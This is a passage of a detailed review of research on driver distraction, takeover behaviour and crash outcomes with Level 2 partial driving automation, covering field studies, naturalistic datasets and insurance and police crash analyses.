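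New users drove on average 4.6 mph faster with the system on than when it was available but off, and owners drove 2.7 mph faster. Klauer and colleagues suggest that drivers may speed up because driving has become easier. But drivers may also switch the system on when traffic is moving fast, which Antin and colleagues acknowledge could explain their own similar result. Neither team could separate the effect of automated steering from that of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead.

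Antin and colleagues also compared 14 people aged 70 to 79 with the 82 younger drivers during their first three hours of use. The older drivers had their cars for six weeks, but none used Level 2 for more than three hours in that time. They took shorter looks away from the road than the younger drivers, whether the system was on or off, and did fewer secondary tasks with it on. The differences may partly reflect location, since the older group drove in the largely suburban and rural area around Blacksburg, Virginia, while the younger group commuted around Washington.

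Across both age groups, the average glance away from the road was longer with Level 2 on, but the number of glances and the total time spent looking away did not clearly differ. The analysis excluded clips in which the driver never looked away, so it cannot show whether automation made drivers more likely to look away at all.

### Three groups in the same Volvos

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT's AgeLab followed drivers through four-week trials of Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan and colleagues, 2021) covers the first ten drivers. They were more likely to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but only in the last two weeks.

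Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed this group again, as group A, and added groups of ten (B) and nine (C). All 29 people lived around Boston and borrowed one of the same two 2017 Volvo S90s. Analysts coded 139 hours of video from motorways and similar roads, at speeds above 25 mph. The table shows the share of time that drivers spent on any "visual-manual" activity, a category that includes using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming and reaching for things:

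| | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B seem to have started cautiously and then relaxed, while group C did other things about a third of the time from the beginning. Road choice is a weaker explanation for the change in groups A and B than for a simple difference between driving with Pilot Assist on and off. It would explain the change only if drivers started using Pilot Assist on different roads, or in different traffic, after two weeks.

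The groups also changed in different ways. In group A, the share of Pilot Assist time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent, and handling a phone rose from 1.3 to 6.3 per cent. Group B almost never let go of the wheel. Its increase came from eating, grooming and similar activities, which rose from 1.1 to 24 per cent of the time (odds ratio 24, interval 7 to 78).

That ratio is based on very little driving. In the coded driving from the last two weeks, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of only 0.6 hours, and 24 per cent of that is about nine minutes. One person eating breakfast on two or three mornings could account for much of it. Group A used Pilot Assist for only one hour in its last two weeks.

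Group C provides firmer evidence because it used Pilot Assist for 26 hours. In the first two weeks, its odds of visual-manual activity were 2.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (interval 1.1 to 4.6). For the last two weeks, the percentages in the table give an odds ratio of about 2.2, but the study's model, which accounts for repeated observations of the same driver, gives 1.3 (0.7 to 2.6). The two estimates most likely differ because the drivers who used Pilot Assist most were also more distracted than the others when they drove manually.

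Much of group C's extra activity may also have been fairly harmless. Across all their driving, these nine people held a phone for 9 per cent of the time but manipulated one for only 0.5 per cent, and they talked hands-free for 9.4 per cent. A driver who talks with a phone in one hand may still be watching the road, though the study did not measure where drivers looked.

Reagan and colleagues cannot say why group C differed, because several things changed at once. Volvo's first software update, in June 2017, kept the steering active on stretches where it used to cut out. The second, in July 2018, made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. In training, groups A and B heard mostly about the system's limits, while group C heard mostly about its benefits and watched a researcher use it first. The researchers also recruited group C by weekly motorway mileage instead of by length of commute.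 The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have led group C to relax sooner.

### Learning to satisfy the warnings

Pilot Assist used steering force as a measure of attention. If sensors detected no hands on the wheel for some time, the car prompted the driver to steer. A driver could pass this check with one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

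Drivers in Group C, who had the more insistent warnings, took their hands off the wheel for only about four seconds at a time, while Group A's hands-off episodes averaged 11 seconds in the last two weeks. Volvo's representatives believe the updates shortened the episodes. Group C nevertheless had the highest rate of visual-manual activity, so warnings about hands may get drivers to hold the wheel without making them pay attention to the road.

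For IIHS, Alex Mueller and colleagues also studied how drivers using Tesla's Autopilot respond to attention warnings. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS*, a news report on the Tesla and Volvo studies, says many drivers disengaged more as they became comfortable with the technology. IIHS president David Harkey said drivers will learn whatever the system teaches them, including that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

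The Utah recordings show similar behaviour. Among drivers who received any warnings, the average rate rose from 0.2 a minute in the first week to nearly 0.4 in the fifth, then fell. Some treated the warnings as a nuisance they could silence by pressing gently on the wheel. Strayer and colleagues take the overall rise as a sign that drivers were monitoring the system less closely, though drivers may also have learned that they could safely ignore the first reminder.

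Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which a few Tesla owners described defeating the sensors to avoid the alerts. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a steering sensor, but in the Fords that the NTSB investigated, a brief look at the road was enough to reset the distraction timer. Only one of the 30 Utah drivers had a car that monitored the eyes, so the study cannot show whether drivers form better habits with cameras.

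### Thirty commuters in Utah

Strayer and colleagues combined a scripted road experiment with six to eight weeks of recordings. Their 30 participants, aged 18 to 55, had no prior experience with Level 2 automation and commuted on a highway for at least 40 minutes a day. Fourteen drove a Tesla Model S or Model 3, nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac CT6. The researchers included several makes so that the results would apply more widely, but had too few drivers to compare one make with another.

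Before and after the weeks of commuting, each person drove along two interstates with a researcher aboard, using automation in one direction and steering manually in the other. I-15 is straight and busy, while I-80 winds through mountains. Throughout, the drivers did a detection response task, with a vibrating device taped to the forearm. These were the average reaction times, in milliseconds:

| | Before, manual | Before, automation | After, manual | After, automation |
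|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15 (straight) | 431 | 476 | 419 | 439 |
| I-80 (winding) | 435 | 483 | 434 | 479 |

Drivers responded more slowly with automation on, although Strayer and colleagues had predicted faster responses if automation reduced the driver's workload. Weeks of practice cut the difference from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight road but hardly changed it on the winding road. The researchers conclude that supervising the car took more attention than driving it, and that drivers relaxed with practice only where the road was simple.

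Slower responses could mean that drivers were watching the road more carefully, but drivers could also respond slowly because they were drowsy, daydreaming, or checking the car's display to see whether the steering was still active.

The researchers also recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes. Theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen with mental effort, and alpha waves towards the back tend to strengthen when people disengage from what they see. Neither differed significantly between manual and automated driving. This is weak evidence that drivers stayed equally engaged, because alpha also did not distinguish driving from sitting in a parked car and responding to the vibrations.

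For the recordings, the researchers added a control that other naturalistic studies lacked. They told participants not to use automation on one randomly chosen day each week. They then picked another day with similar weather, when participants could use it freely, and coded the interstate part of both commutes. They first covered the automation indicator in the video with painter's tape so that the coders wouldn't know whether automation was on.

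The coded video totalled 297 hours, 124 of them with automation on. The next table shows the share of time drivers spent on each behaviour. The column for automation days overall is calculated from the published averages, weighted by the 124 hours with automation on and the 37 hours in which drivers chose to steer.

| | Automation on | Manual by choice | Automation days overall | No-automation days |
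|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 4.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| All phone and screen tasks done by hand | 11.9% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Listening to the radio | 80.3% | 69.9% | 77.9% | 73.9% |
| Signs of fatigue | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Fidgeting, eating and grooming | 6.9% | 4.6% | 6.3% | 8.8% |

Radio listening was the only secondary task that was clearly more common with automation on than on the no-automation days. The differences in texting and in signs of fatigue, such as yawning or heavy eyelids, could be due to chance. Researchers in an ordinary naturalistic study would have had only the first two columns, where both differences are much larger. They would have reported that drivers texted two-thirds more with automation on and showed signs of fatigue four times as often.

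Strayer and colleagues mainly compared the first column with the last. That comparison is still biased towards finding an effect, because days without automation include the difficult stretches on which drivers would have switched the system off. The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both cover whole commutes, and they show almost no difference in texting and other tasks done by hand.

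Cooper and colleagues conclude that automation does not by itself increase fatigue, and that drivers use it on undemanding roads, where they are already at risk of fatigue. The data fit that explanation but do not rule out a harmful effect. Based on the published statistics, texting with automation on could be anywhere from slightly less common to about 60 per cent more common than on no-automation days, and signs of fatigue could be more than twice as common.

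Comparing days with and without automation could also miss a lasting change in habit. Phone and screen tasks done by hand rose from 5 per cent of the time in the first week to 14 per cent in the eighth, with no clear difference between manual and automated driving. If automation led drivers to use their phones more and they kept the habit when driving manually, phone use would rise on both kinds of day. A group that never had automation would have shown whether automation caused the rise, but the study did not include one.

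A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that drivers may have been on their best behaviour for the first few days in a borrowed car with cameras. The timing is consistent with this, as texting jumped from 0.4 to 4.4 per cent between the first and second weeks and increased little after that. The same initial caution could have affected the Volvo trials, where groups A and C also did more visual-manual activities in the last two weeks when they drove manually.

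In surveys, the Utah drivers said they did more things unrelated to driving when automation was on, and that they became more comfortable letting their minds wander. The video can't confirm or contradict the second claim, because a daydreaming driver may still face the road.

### Why Utah and the insurance institute disagree

The two sets of results are more alike than their conclusions. Reagan and colleagues compared driving with Pilot Assist to driving when drivers chose to steer. By that comparison, the Utah drivers also did more with automation on. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from Utah's control days, which the Volvo trials did not have.

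Differing definitions explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. Group B's large increase was almost entirely in eating, grooming and similar activities. Utah's coders recorded these as fidgeting, which was, if anything, less common with automation on than on days without automation.

The drivers also had very different amounts of practice. In the coded driving over four weeks, drivers in groups A and B used Pilot Assist for an average of less than 20 minutes each, and those in group C for just under three hours. The typical driver in all three groups was still in the first phase, as Klauer and colleagues define it. Utah's drivers averaged about four hours each in video from only one day a week, so their total use was several times that. Boston drivers in week four were therefore at a different stage from Utah drivers in week four.

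Cars and roads may also matter. Nine Utah drivers had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, but most had other systems, with different warnings and conditions for switching off. In the Utah experiment, practice reduced the load of automation only on the straight interstate. Practice may soon leave attention to spare for someone who drives the same easy motorway every day, as it perhaps did for group C, but not for someone on a mountain road.

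The finding that automation took more effort came from the drives with a researcher in the car, where drivers were responding to vibrations instead of choosing what to do. It is compatible with drivers being distracted on ordinary trips, because supervising a machine can be tiring and a driver left alone may cope by picking up a phone.

The Utah study gives the better estimate of automation's effect because the researchers chose the days on which drivers could use it. The study shows that comparing driving with automation on and off can greatly exaggerate the effect, but 30 drivers are too few to show that the effect is zero. The Volvo trials provide some evidence that drivers relax as they use automation more, but not enough to estimate by how much.

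More distraction would not necessarily mean more crashes. Reagan and colleagues think a secondary task should be safer, all else being equal, when the car is helping to steer and brake, but they say nobody has yet demonstrated this. Virginia Tech's list of high-risk tasks comes from SHRP 2, whose cars did not have Level 2 automation. Even if automation makes each text less dangerous, it could still do harm if drivers text much more or are looking down when the system fails.

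### Larger samples

*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) analysed four sets of recordings: one of drivers new to Level 2, two of experienced users and one of people in cars without automation. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, with Level 2 on than when it was available but off. People new to Level 2 spent longer than experienced users on tasks using the dashboard and central controls. The sample is larger than in earlier studies, so the difference between driving with Level 2 on and off is less likely to be due to chance, but drivers may still have switched the system on where they would have done more secondary tasks anyway.

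The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project with Virginia Tech that uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. The researchers plan to examine whether people switch Level 2 on because they are about to do something distracting or are getting drowsy. They could check what happens in the minute before activation. If drivers switch the system on and then reach for a phone, they are probably planning their phone use around it. If they were yawning beforehand, automation did not cause the drowsiness, though it may have encouraged them to keep driving.

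The recordings are also newer. Most of the studies described here used cars from 2015 to 2018, and carmakers have since refined the steering and added cameras that monitor the driver. The foundation had published no results from the project by July 2026.

The researchers also plan to study distraction and drowsiness in crashes and near-crashes. If all 230 people drove 10,000 miles a year for 18 months, and had near-crashes as often as SHRP 2's drivers, the recordings would contain about 265 near-crashes. If drivers used Level 2 for a third of their miles, perhaps 90 of these would occur with it on. That could be enough to detect a large increase in phone use before near-crashes, but probably not a small one.

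## Taking back control: what road recordings show

In most takeover studies, a person sits in a simulator of a self-driving car, often playing a game or doing some other absorbing task. An alarm sounds a few seconds before the car reaches a hazard, and the researchers time how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, cite a review of 129 takeover studies that found average times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

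On the road, drivers often take back control without an alarm. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings contributed by owners of cars with Level 2 systems and found that drivers started 92.5 per cent of the takeovers themselves. Measuring how quickly people respond to an alarm reveals little about when such drivers decide to step in, or whether they do so early enough.

### The dispute over alarm experiments

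de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, argue that the alarm experiment is popular partly because it is easy to run and publish. A university can do it with a basic simulator and a group of students, and it reliably produces reaction times that suit statistical tests. Most studies allow five to seven seconds between the alarm and the hazard. With less time, some participants would crash and leave unusable data. With more, their responses would vary so much that it would be hard to compare conditions. The three researchers admit that they took part enthusiastically in this kind of work themselves.

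They also doubt that the experiment resembles real driving. To give seven seconds' warning at 120 km/h, a car would have to detect the hazard reliably from 233 metres away. A car that could do that could presumably brake by itself. In practice, the automation often misses the problem. Trained safety drivers started about three-quarters of the 159,840 disengagements in US tests of self-driving vehicles. Takeover experiments also last only 51 minutes on average, which gives people little time to become drowsy.

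The best reason to keep the alarm is that Level 3 cars rely on it to call back drivers who have looked away, so designers have to know how much warning people need. A car can detect that its mapped motorway is about to end without being able to drive on the next road, so de Winter and colleagues go too far when they reply that a car able to give such warnings unfailingly might as well drive itself completely. They accept that a car could give 20 seconds or more of warning at the end of a mapped motorway, so their criticism is stronger against short warning times than against the alarm itself.

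Some questions are too dangerous to study in traffic. For *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, researchers reclined participants' seats to 45 degrees in a simulator, told some they could sleep, and later gave them 30 seconds to take over. Simulators can also test takeovers without an alarm. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, participants supervised a simulated car on bends and decided for themselves when to take control.

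Takeover experiments can give different results in a real car than in a simulator. Simulator studies had found that people drive worse just after a period of automation, so Pipkorn and colleagues tested 17 Volvo employees on a track. In a Wizard-of-Oz car, each participant played a tablet game for 4.5 or 14 minutes before the car requested a takeover, 9 to 11 seconds ahead of cones imitating roadworks. Everyone took over well before the cones, and nobody crashed. Participants began steering as early as in manual driving, or earlier, though they drove slightly faster. The warning was longer and the speed lower than in most simulator studies, so the real car may not be the reason they did better.

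### Tesla drivers who step in unprompted

Researchers at MIT have recorded ordinary trips in cars with Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise, both Level 2 systems. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* examines 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. The car itself started only 0.5 per cent of the nearly 20,000 disengagements in the MIT data, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*.

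The researchers looked for "tricky situations" around these disengagements. According to *MIT Study*, a post by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 per cent of the situations and responded in time in another 4.5 per cent. The rest fell under "other", and none involved a slow or missed response. The researchers concluded that drivers stayed vigilant enough to supervise the system.

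The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argues that this falls well short of settling the concerns about Autopilot. The researchers' sampling method supports that objection. They began with disengagements, so a driver who overlooked a hazard and left Autopilot on would not appear in the sample. This partly explains why they found no missed responses.

Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) studied 525 Autopilot takeovers by eight men and 214 Super Cruise takeovers by eight others. They sorted the takeovers by how the car moved in the following ten seconds. In about two-thirds, the driver continued at highway speed with little change in speed or direction. In most of the others, the driver braked hard, sometimes for an exit only seconds away. Roughly 40 per cent of all takeovers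 came within a minute of leaving the highway. The rarest kinds involved sharp steering or acceleration in slow traffic.

Drivers also often take back control to change lanes. *Characterizing the use of Tesla’s Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 Tesla drivers, who changed lanes by hand more often than they let the car do it. Yang and colleagues also cite interviews in which Tesla drivers said they switched Autopilot off when it braked harshly or when they did not trust it on a particular road. An experiment that puts every participant through the same emergency cannot cover this variety of reasons.

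The Tesla recordings also show where drivers looked. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), based on 290 driver-initiated takeovers in non-critical conditions, found that glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, glances down or at the centre screen rose above 18 per cent immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, and hands-free driving increased by 32 per cent. Boredom would take longer to set in, so this quick change suggests that drivers had been waiting to look away.

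### Super Cruise drivers who get a request

Requests to take over were much more common in the Cadillacs. Between April 2018 and May 2019, fourteen people around Boston each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month. They covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, and the system requested an immediate takeover 265 times, about once every 21 miles. The alarm experiment is therefore closer to real driving than it appears from the Tesla figures.

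But these requests were rarely like the emergencies in a simulator. The system made them when, for example, the car entered a construction zone, the driver accelerated too far, or part of the system failed. Most came in daylight on dry roads. The MIT researchers analysed the 187 requests for which they could see the driver's eyes and hands. In 89 per cent of them, the car handed back only the steering and kept controlling its speed. It also kept steering until the driver took over.

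Drivers had both hands off the wheel 78 per cent of the time before the request to take back control. Most had at least one hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds of the request. Those who had been driving hands-free took an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those already holding the wheel.

Attention took longer to recover. The share of glances at the road fell from 80 to 69 per cent, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The researchers think drivers were checking what the system was doing. Glances at the road did not begin to recover until 6.1 seconds after the request, and drivers still looked at the road less than before it. The analysis stopped at ten seconds, so it does not show when glances fully recovered. Timing only the return of the hands would have missed most of this disruption. A clearer display might shorten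 it. The study covered 14 drivers and one model of car, so the timings may not apply to other systems.

Super Cruise drivers also took control without a request from the system, and more often than researchers had expected. Pnina Gershon, who led an earlier analysis, told American Press (*Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, 2021) that she had thought people would keep the system on until they left the highway.

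### 16,446 takeovers from owners' logs

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied far more drivers by using recordings from people's own cars. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. It combines the researchers' own recordings around Tampa, Florida, with drives contributed by users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai. Openpilot can control the car or only record while the carmaker's system does. Carmakers' systems were in use in about two-thirds of the clips.

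Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the automation disengaged. Signal-based rules and human reviewers sorted the clips by what the driver was doing:

| Situation | Clips |
|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another car | 6,329 |
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 |

Turns, stops and lane changes account for 60 per cent of the total. Wang and Zhou excluded these because a driver who brakes for a red light is not correcting the automation. They analysed 6,206 takeovers from the first group. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79 per cent of the time (kappa 0.53). The 6,206 takeovers therefore probably include some planned manoeuvres.

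Drivers began to act before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of takeovers that involved braking or steering. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake is one of the usual ways to switch the automation off. The result mainly shows that disengagement is a poor starting point for timing a driver's response. Without an alarm, the recordings also contain no signal from which to measure a reaction time.

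### How the margin can shrink after a prompt takeover

Wang and Zhou found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

An invented example shows how this can happen even when the driver acts at once. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) is 50 metres behind one travelling at a steady 20. The gap is closing at ten metres per second, so time-to-collision is five seconds. The driver takes over and brakes gently for one second, then harder:

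| Time since takeover | Braking in the previous second | Gap | Closing speed | Time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | None | 50 m | 10 m/s | 5.0 seconds |
| 1 second | 1 m/s² | 40.5 m | 9 m/s | 4.5 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 4 m/s² | 33.5 m | 5 m/s | 6.7 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 4 m/s² | 30.5 m | 1 m/s | 30.5 seconds |

The gap shrinks throughout, because the car behind is still faster. Time-to-collision falls at first and then rises, since it depends on both the gap and the closing speed. It starts to rise once the driver brakes hard enough:

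braking needed = closing speed² ÷ gap

This assumes the car ahead keeps a steady speed. In the example, the braking needed at takeover is 10² ÷ 50, or 2 m/s². The driver first brakes gently, at only half that rate, so the margin keeps shrinking even though the driver took over immediately.

The 78.5 per cent figure does not mean that taking over made the situation worse. With no braking, time-to-collision would have fallen by one second every second. The comparison also counts even small drops, so an event can qualify simply because the danger had not yet peaked when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou say their data cannot show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

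Most of the takeovers were not close calls. Time-to-collision fell below two seconds in 142 of the 3,662 takeovers that the researchers could check, or about 4 per cent. In the 2,031 events in which the car was closing on the one ahead, they estimate that half of the conflicts resolved within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five. They counted a conflict as resolved once, for at least a second, the car had stopped closing or time-to-collision had returned to its level before the takeover. These estimates are uncertain because the recorder lost track of the car ahead in 772 of the events, and the researchers had to assume that those conflicts ended much like the others.

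When drivers braked, average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou argue that a car's emergency system should keep assessing the risk during this period and be ready to add braking if the driver's is too weak. They do not propose 1.2 seconds as a trigger, because it comes from an average curve and individual events differ.

They also reviewed 749 of the more serious events and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible on video, but the car's recorded signals omitted it, included it late, or did not match the video. It is unclear from the logs whether a sensor or the software was at fault. If the automation used the same faulty data, it could not have requested a takeover in time. This possibility supports de Winter and colleagues' call for more research on failures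 without an alarm.

### Braking as a response to looming

A car ahead appears to grow as a driver approaches it, and faster when the gap is small or closing quickly. Researchers call this looming. Wang and Zhou measure it as closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of time-to-collision. At the start of the example above, looming is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2 per second.

They fitted a standard car-following formula to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same car for at least five seconds:

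braking = 3.21 × own speed^0.74 × gap^(−0.22) × looming

The formula uses metres and seconds, and the driver responds to the gap and looming from about a third of a second earlier. In the example, it gives braking of about 3.4 m/s², more than the 2 m/s² needed to stop time-to-collision from falling. But the model also allows for the time a car takes to build up braking force, so the margin would still shrink briefly.

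The formula predicted the gap over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.34 metres when the researchers supplied the real movements of the car ahead, and 1.84 metres when they had to predict those too. A widely used alternative did almost as well, so the fit does not prove that drivers respond to looming. However, Safe-D (2021) adds evidence that they do. Drawing on SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes and a simulator experiment, it reports that models based on looming matched drivers' responses better than models with a fixed reaction time.

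Wang and Zhou then applied the formula to the moments before takeover, to see whether drivers step in when the automation brakes later than a person would. For each 0.01 per second of looming above what the formula predicted for a human driver, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher. This is consistent with drivers intervening when the car gets closer than they would have allowed. However, excess looming adds little to the prediction of takeovers, raising the score from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

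### What the contributed logs leave out

Logs from owners give researchers hundreds of drivers in dozens of models without the expense of fitting equipment to each car. But people who install openpilot are unlikely to be typical drivers. They may know the limits of automation better than most owners and intervene sooner, or they may trust it more. Some drivers also contribute far more data than others. In BATON, which uses similar logs, five of the 150 drivers in the main analysis supplied 31 per cent of the hours, and 80 supplied less than half an hour each. Wang and Zhou found that the link between looming and disengagement held without the five drivers who contributed most, so those five do not explain the result, but the other 359 are still unlikely to be typical drivers.

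The ADAS-TO clips also contain no view of the driver. Each consists of a video of the road ahead, a file of background details and 13 files of vehicle signals. An analyst can see that a driver braked late but not whether the driver was looking at a phone, so researchers cannot use the clips to connect takeovers with the distraction that other naturalistic studies measure.

BATON adds cabin video and covers 781 drives by 173 people, with no drives reused from ADAS-TO. Wang and colleagues obtained permission directly from each contributor, even for drives the owner had already shared publicly. Contributors can withdraw their data. To protect privacy, the public version replaces the cabin video with numerical summaries that researchers cannot turn back into images. Researchers must pass strict screening to see the original video.

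Even with the cabin camera, software could barely predict when a driver was about to take over. One model scored 0.48 at detecting takeovers when it could use the driver's braking and steering, compared with 0.12 for guessing. When Wang and colleagues removed those signals and cut off the recording at least a second before the driver acted, the model scored 0.06, compared with 0.04 for guessing. They suggest that tracking gaze or physical signs such as heart rate might improve the predictions.

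ADAS-TO can show how drivers take over, but not how often they fail to take over when they should, because it includes a clip only if the automation disengaged. This is the most serious gap, as in the MIT study of tricky situations. Wang and Zhou compared takeovers with stretches in which the automation stayed on, but they chose stretches with no driver input and did not check whether the driver should have acted.

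Researchers could look for such failures in recordings of whole drives, like those in BATON, but they would need many more recordings. BATON has about 81 hours of driving with automation on. Even at an average of 60 mph, that is less than 5,000 miles, too few to expect one near-crash at SHRP 2's rate.

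## Crash records and investigations as a check on field studies

Studies of driver behaviour can show that drivers look away more or brake late, but only counts of serious crashes can show whether a feature prevents them. Recordings too short to capture a near-crash cannot measure deaths, and near-crashes are an imperfect substitute for the worst crashes. Researchers therefore also use police records, insurance claims and investigations of individual crashes.

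### How many miles it would take

NHTSA's current study of Level 2 systems, Daisy, shows the size of the problem. Suppose that all 144 drivers cover 12,000 miles a year, slightly more than the 10,000 assumed earlier, for 18 months:

144 × 12,000 × 1.5 = 2.6 million miles

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At that rate, a study of this size would record an average of 0.03 deaths. It would have a 97 per cent chance of recording none even if Level 2 made no difference to safety, so the absence of deaths would be very weak evidence about Level 2's effect on safety.

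If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none over a given distance is e^(−rate × distance). To show with 95 per cent confidence that a feature lowers the death rate, a study without any deaths has to cover enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

death-free miles needed = ln(20) ÷ death rate ≈ 3 ÷ death rate

At a rounded rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 250 million miles. At the 2025 rate, it is 272 million miles, about 105 times the distance driven in the Daisy study. The same 144 drivers would need almost 158 years to cover that distance.

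The required mileage grows as roads become safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026. That rate would raise the requirement to 303 million miles, though one quarter is a poor guide to a whole year. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit that keeps a separate count, gives a rate of 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

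These distances also assume the most favourable case, in which nobody dies. With a single death, a study would need about 430 million miles at the 2025 rate. If the feature reduced deaths by 20 per cent, which would be a major achievement, a study would need roughly 5 billion miles to show it. The national rate also covers every kind of road and vehicle. If deaths are half as common on the roads where people use the feature, all of these distances double.

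### Comparing cars with and without the feature

Insurance claims cover enough driving to compare large numbers of cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, has used them to compare cars with and without particular features. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) describes two HLDI studies from 2021. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction.

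BMWs with collision warning and emergency braking had 13 per cent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer. BMW's Level 2 system again brought no further reduction. Cruise control may not explain the larger reduction, because Cicchino found that the BMWs with it also had better emergency braking. Their braking system used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph. Carmakers sell features in packages, so a comparison between two versions of a car may measure something other than the feature of interest.

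IIHS points out that the claims data do not show what type of road a crash happened on or whether the system was switched on. The many claims for low-speed collisions could therefore hide a benefit on motorways.

Cicchino, of IIHS, looked for such a benefit in police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. Vehicle identification numbers showed which features each car had, and odometer readings gave an estimate of the miles driven. The main analysis covered only motorways and similar roads. It counted only crashes that Level 2 might prevent, in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally.

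The analysis adjusted for the car's model and model year, the state, and the driver's age and sex. It could not adjust for temperament, and people who pay extra for ProPILOT Assist may be more careful drivers or drive in different places. To check for this, Cicchino repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use Level 2. If automation prevents crashes, the difference should appear mainly on motorways, rather than on both types of road as it would if it came from the buyers or other features of the car.

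The table gives the crash rate of cars with Level 2 divided by the rate of those with only the relevant crash-avoidance features, with 95 per cent intervals:

| | Motorways and similar roads | Limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

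Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but the reduction was even larger on slow roads, so Cicchino doubts that automation was the reason. Headlights may be part of the explanation. The difference in lane departures on motorways was larger in the dark, and some Rogues had headlights that IIHS rated poor while others had better ones. The data did not show which headlights each car had.

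The slow-road check is weak because an odometer doesn't show which roads a car used. Cicchino had to divide the crashes on each type of road by the miles driven on all roads. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways than owners without it, the study would understate the system's benefit there and overstate it on slow roads. That could produce the Nissan pattern even if automation prevented some crashes.

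### Why emergency braking gives a clearer answer

The same method gives a much clearer result for automatic emergency braking. Rogues with emergency braking and forward collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead on motorways 49 per cent less often than Rogues with neither (interval 29 to 64 per cent). The paper's discussion misstates the reduction as 51 per cent, which is the share of crashes that remained. Cicchino also cites US studies of several carmakers that estimated reductions of 49 to 50 per cent across all roads.

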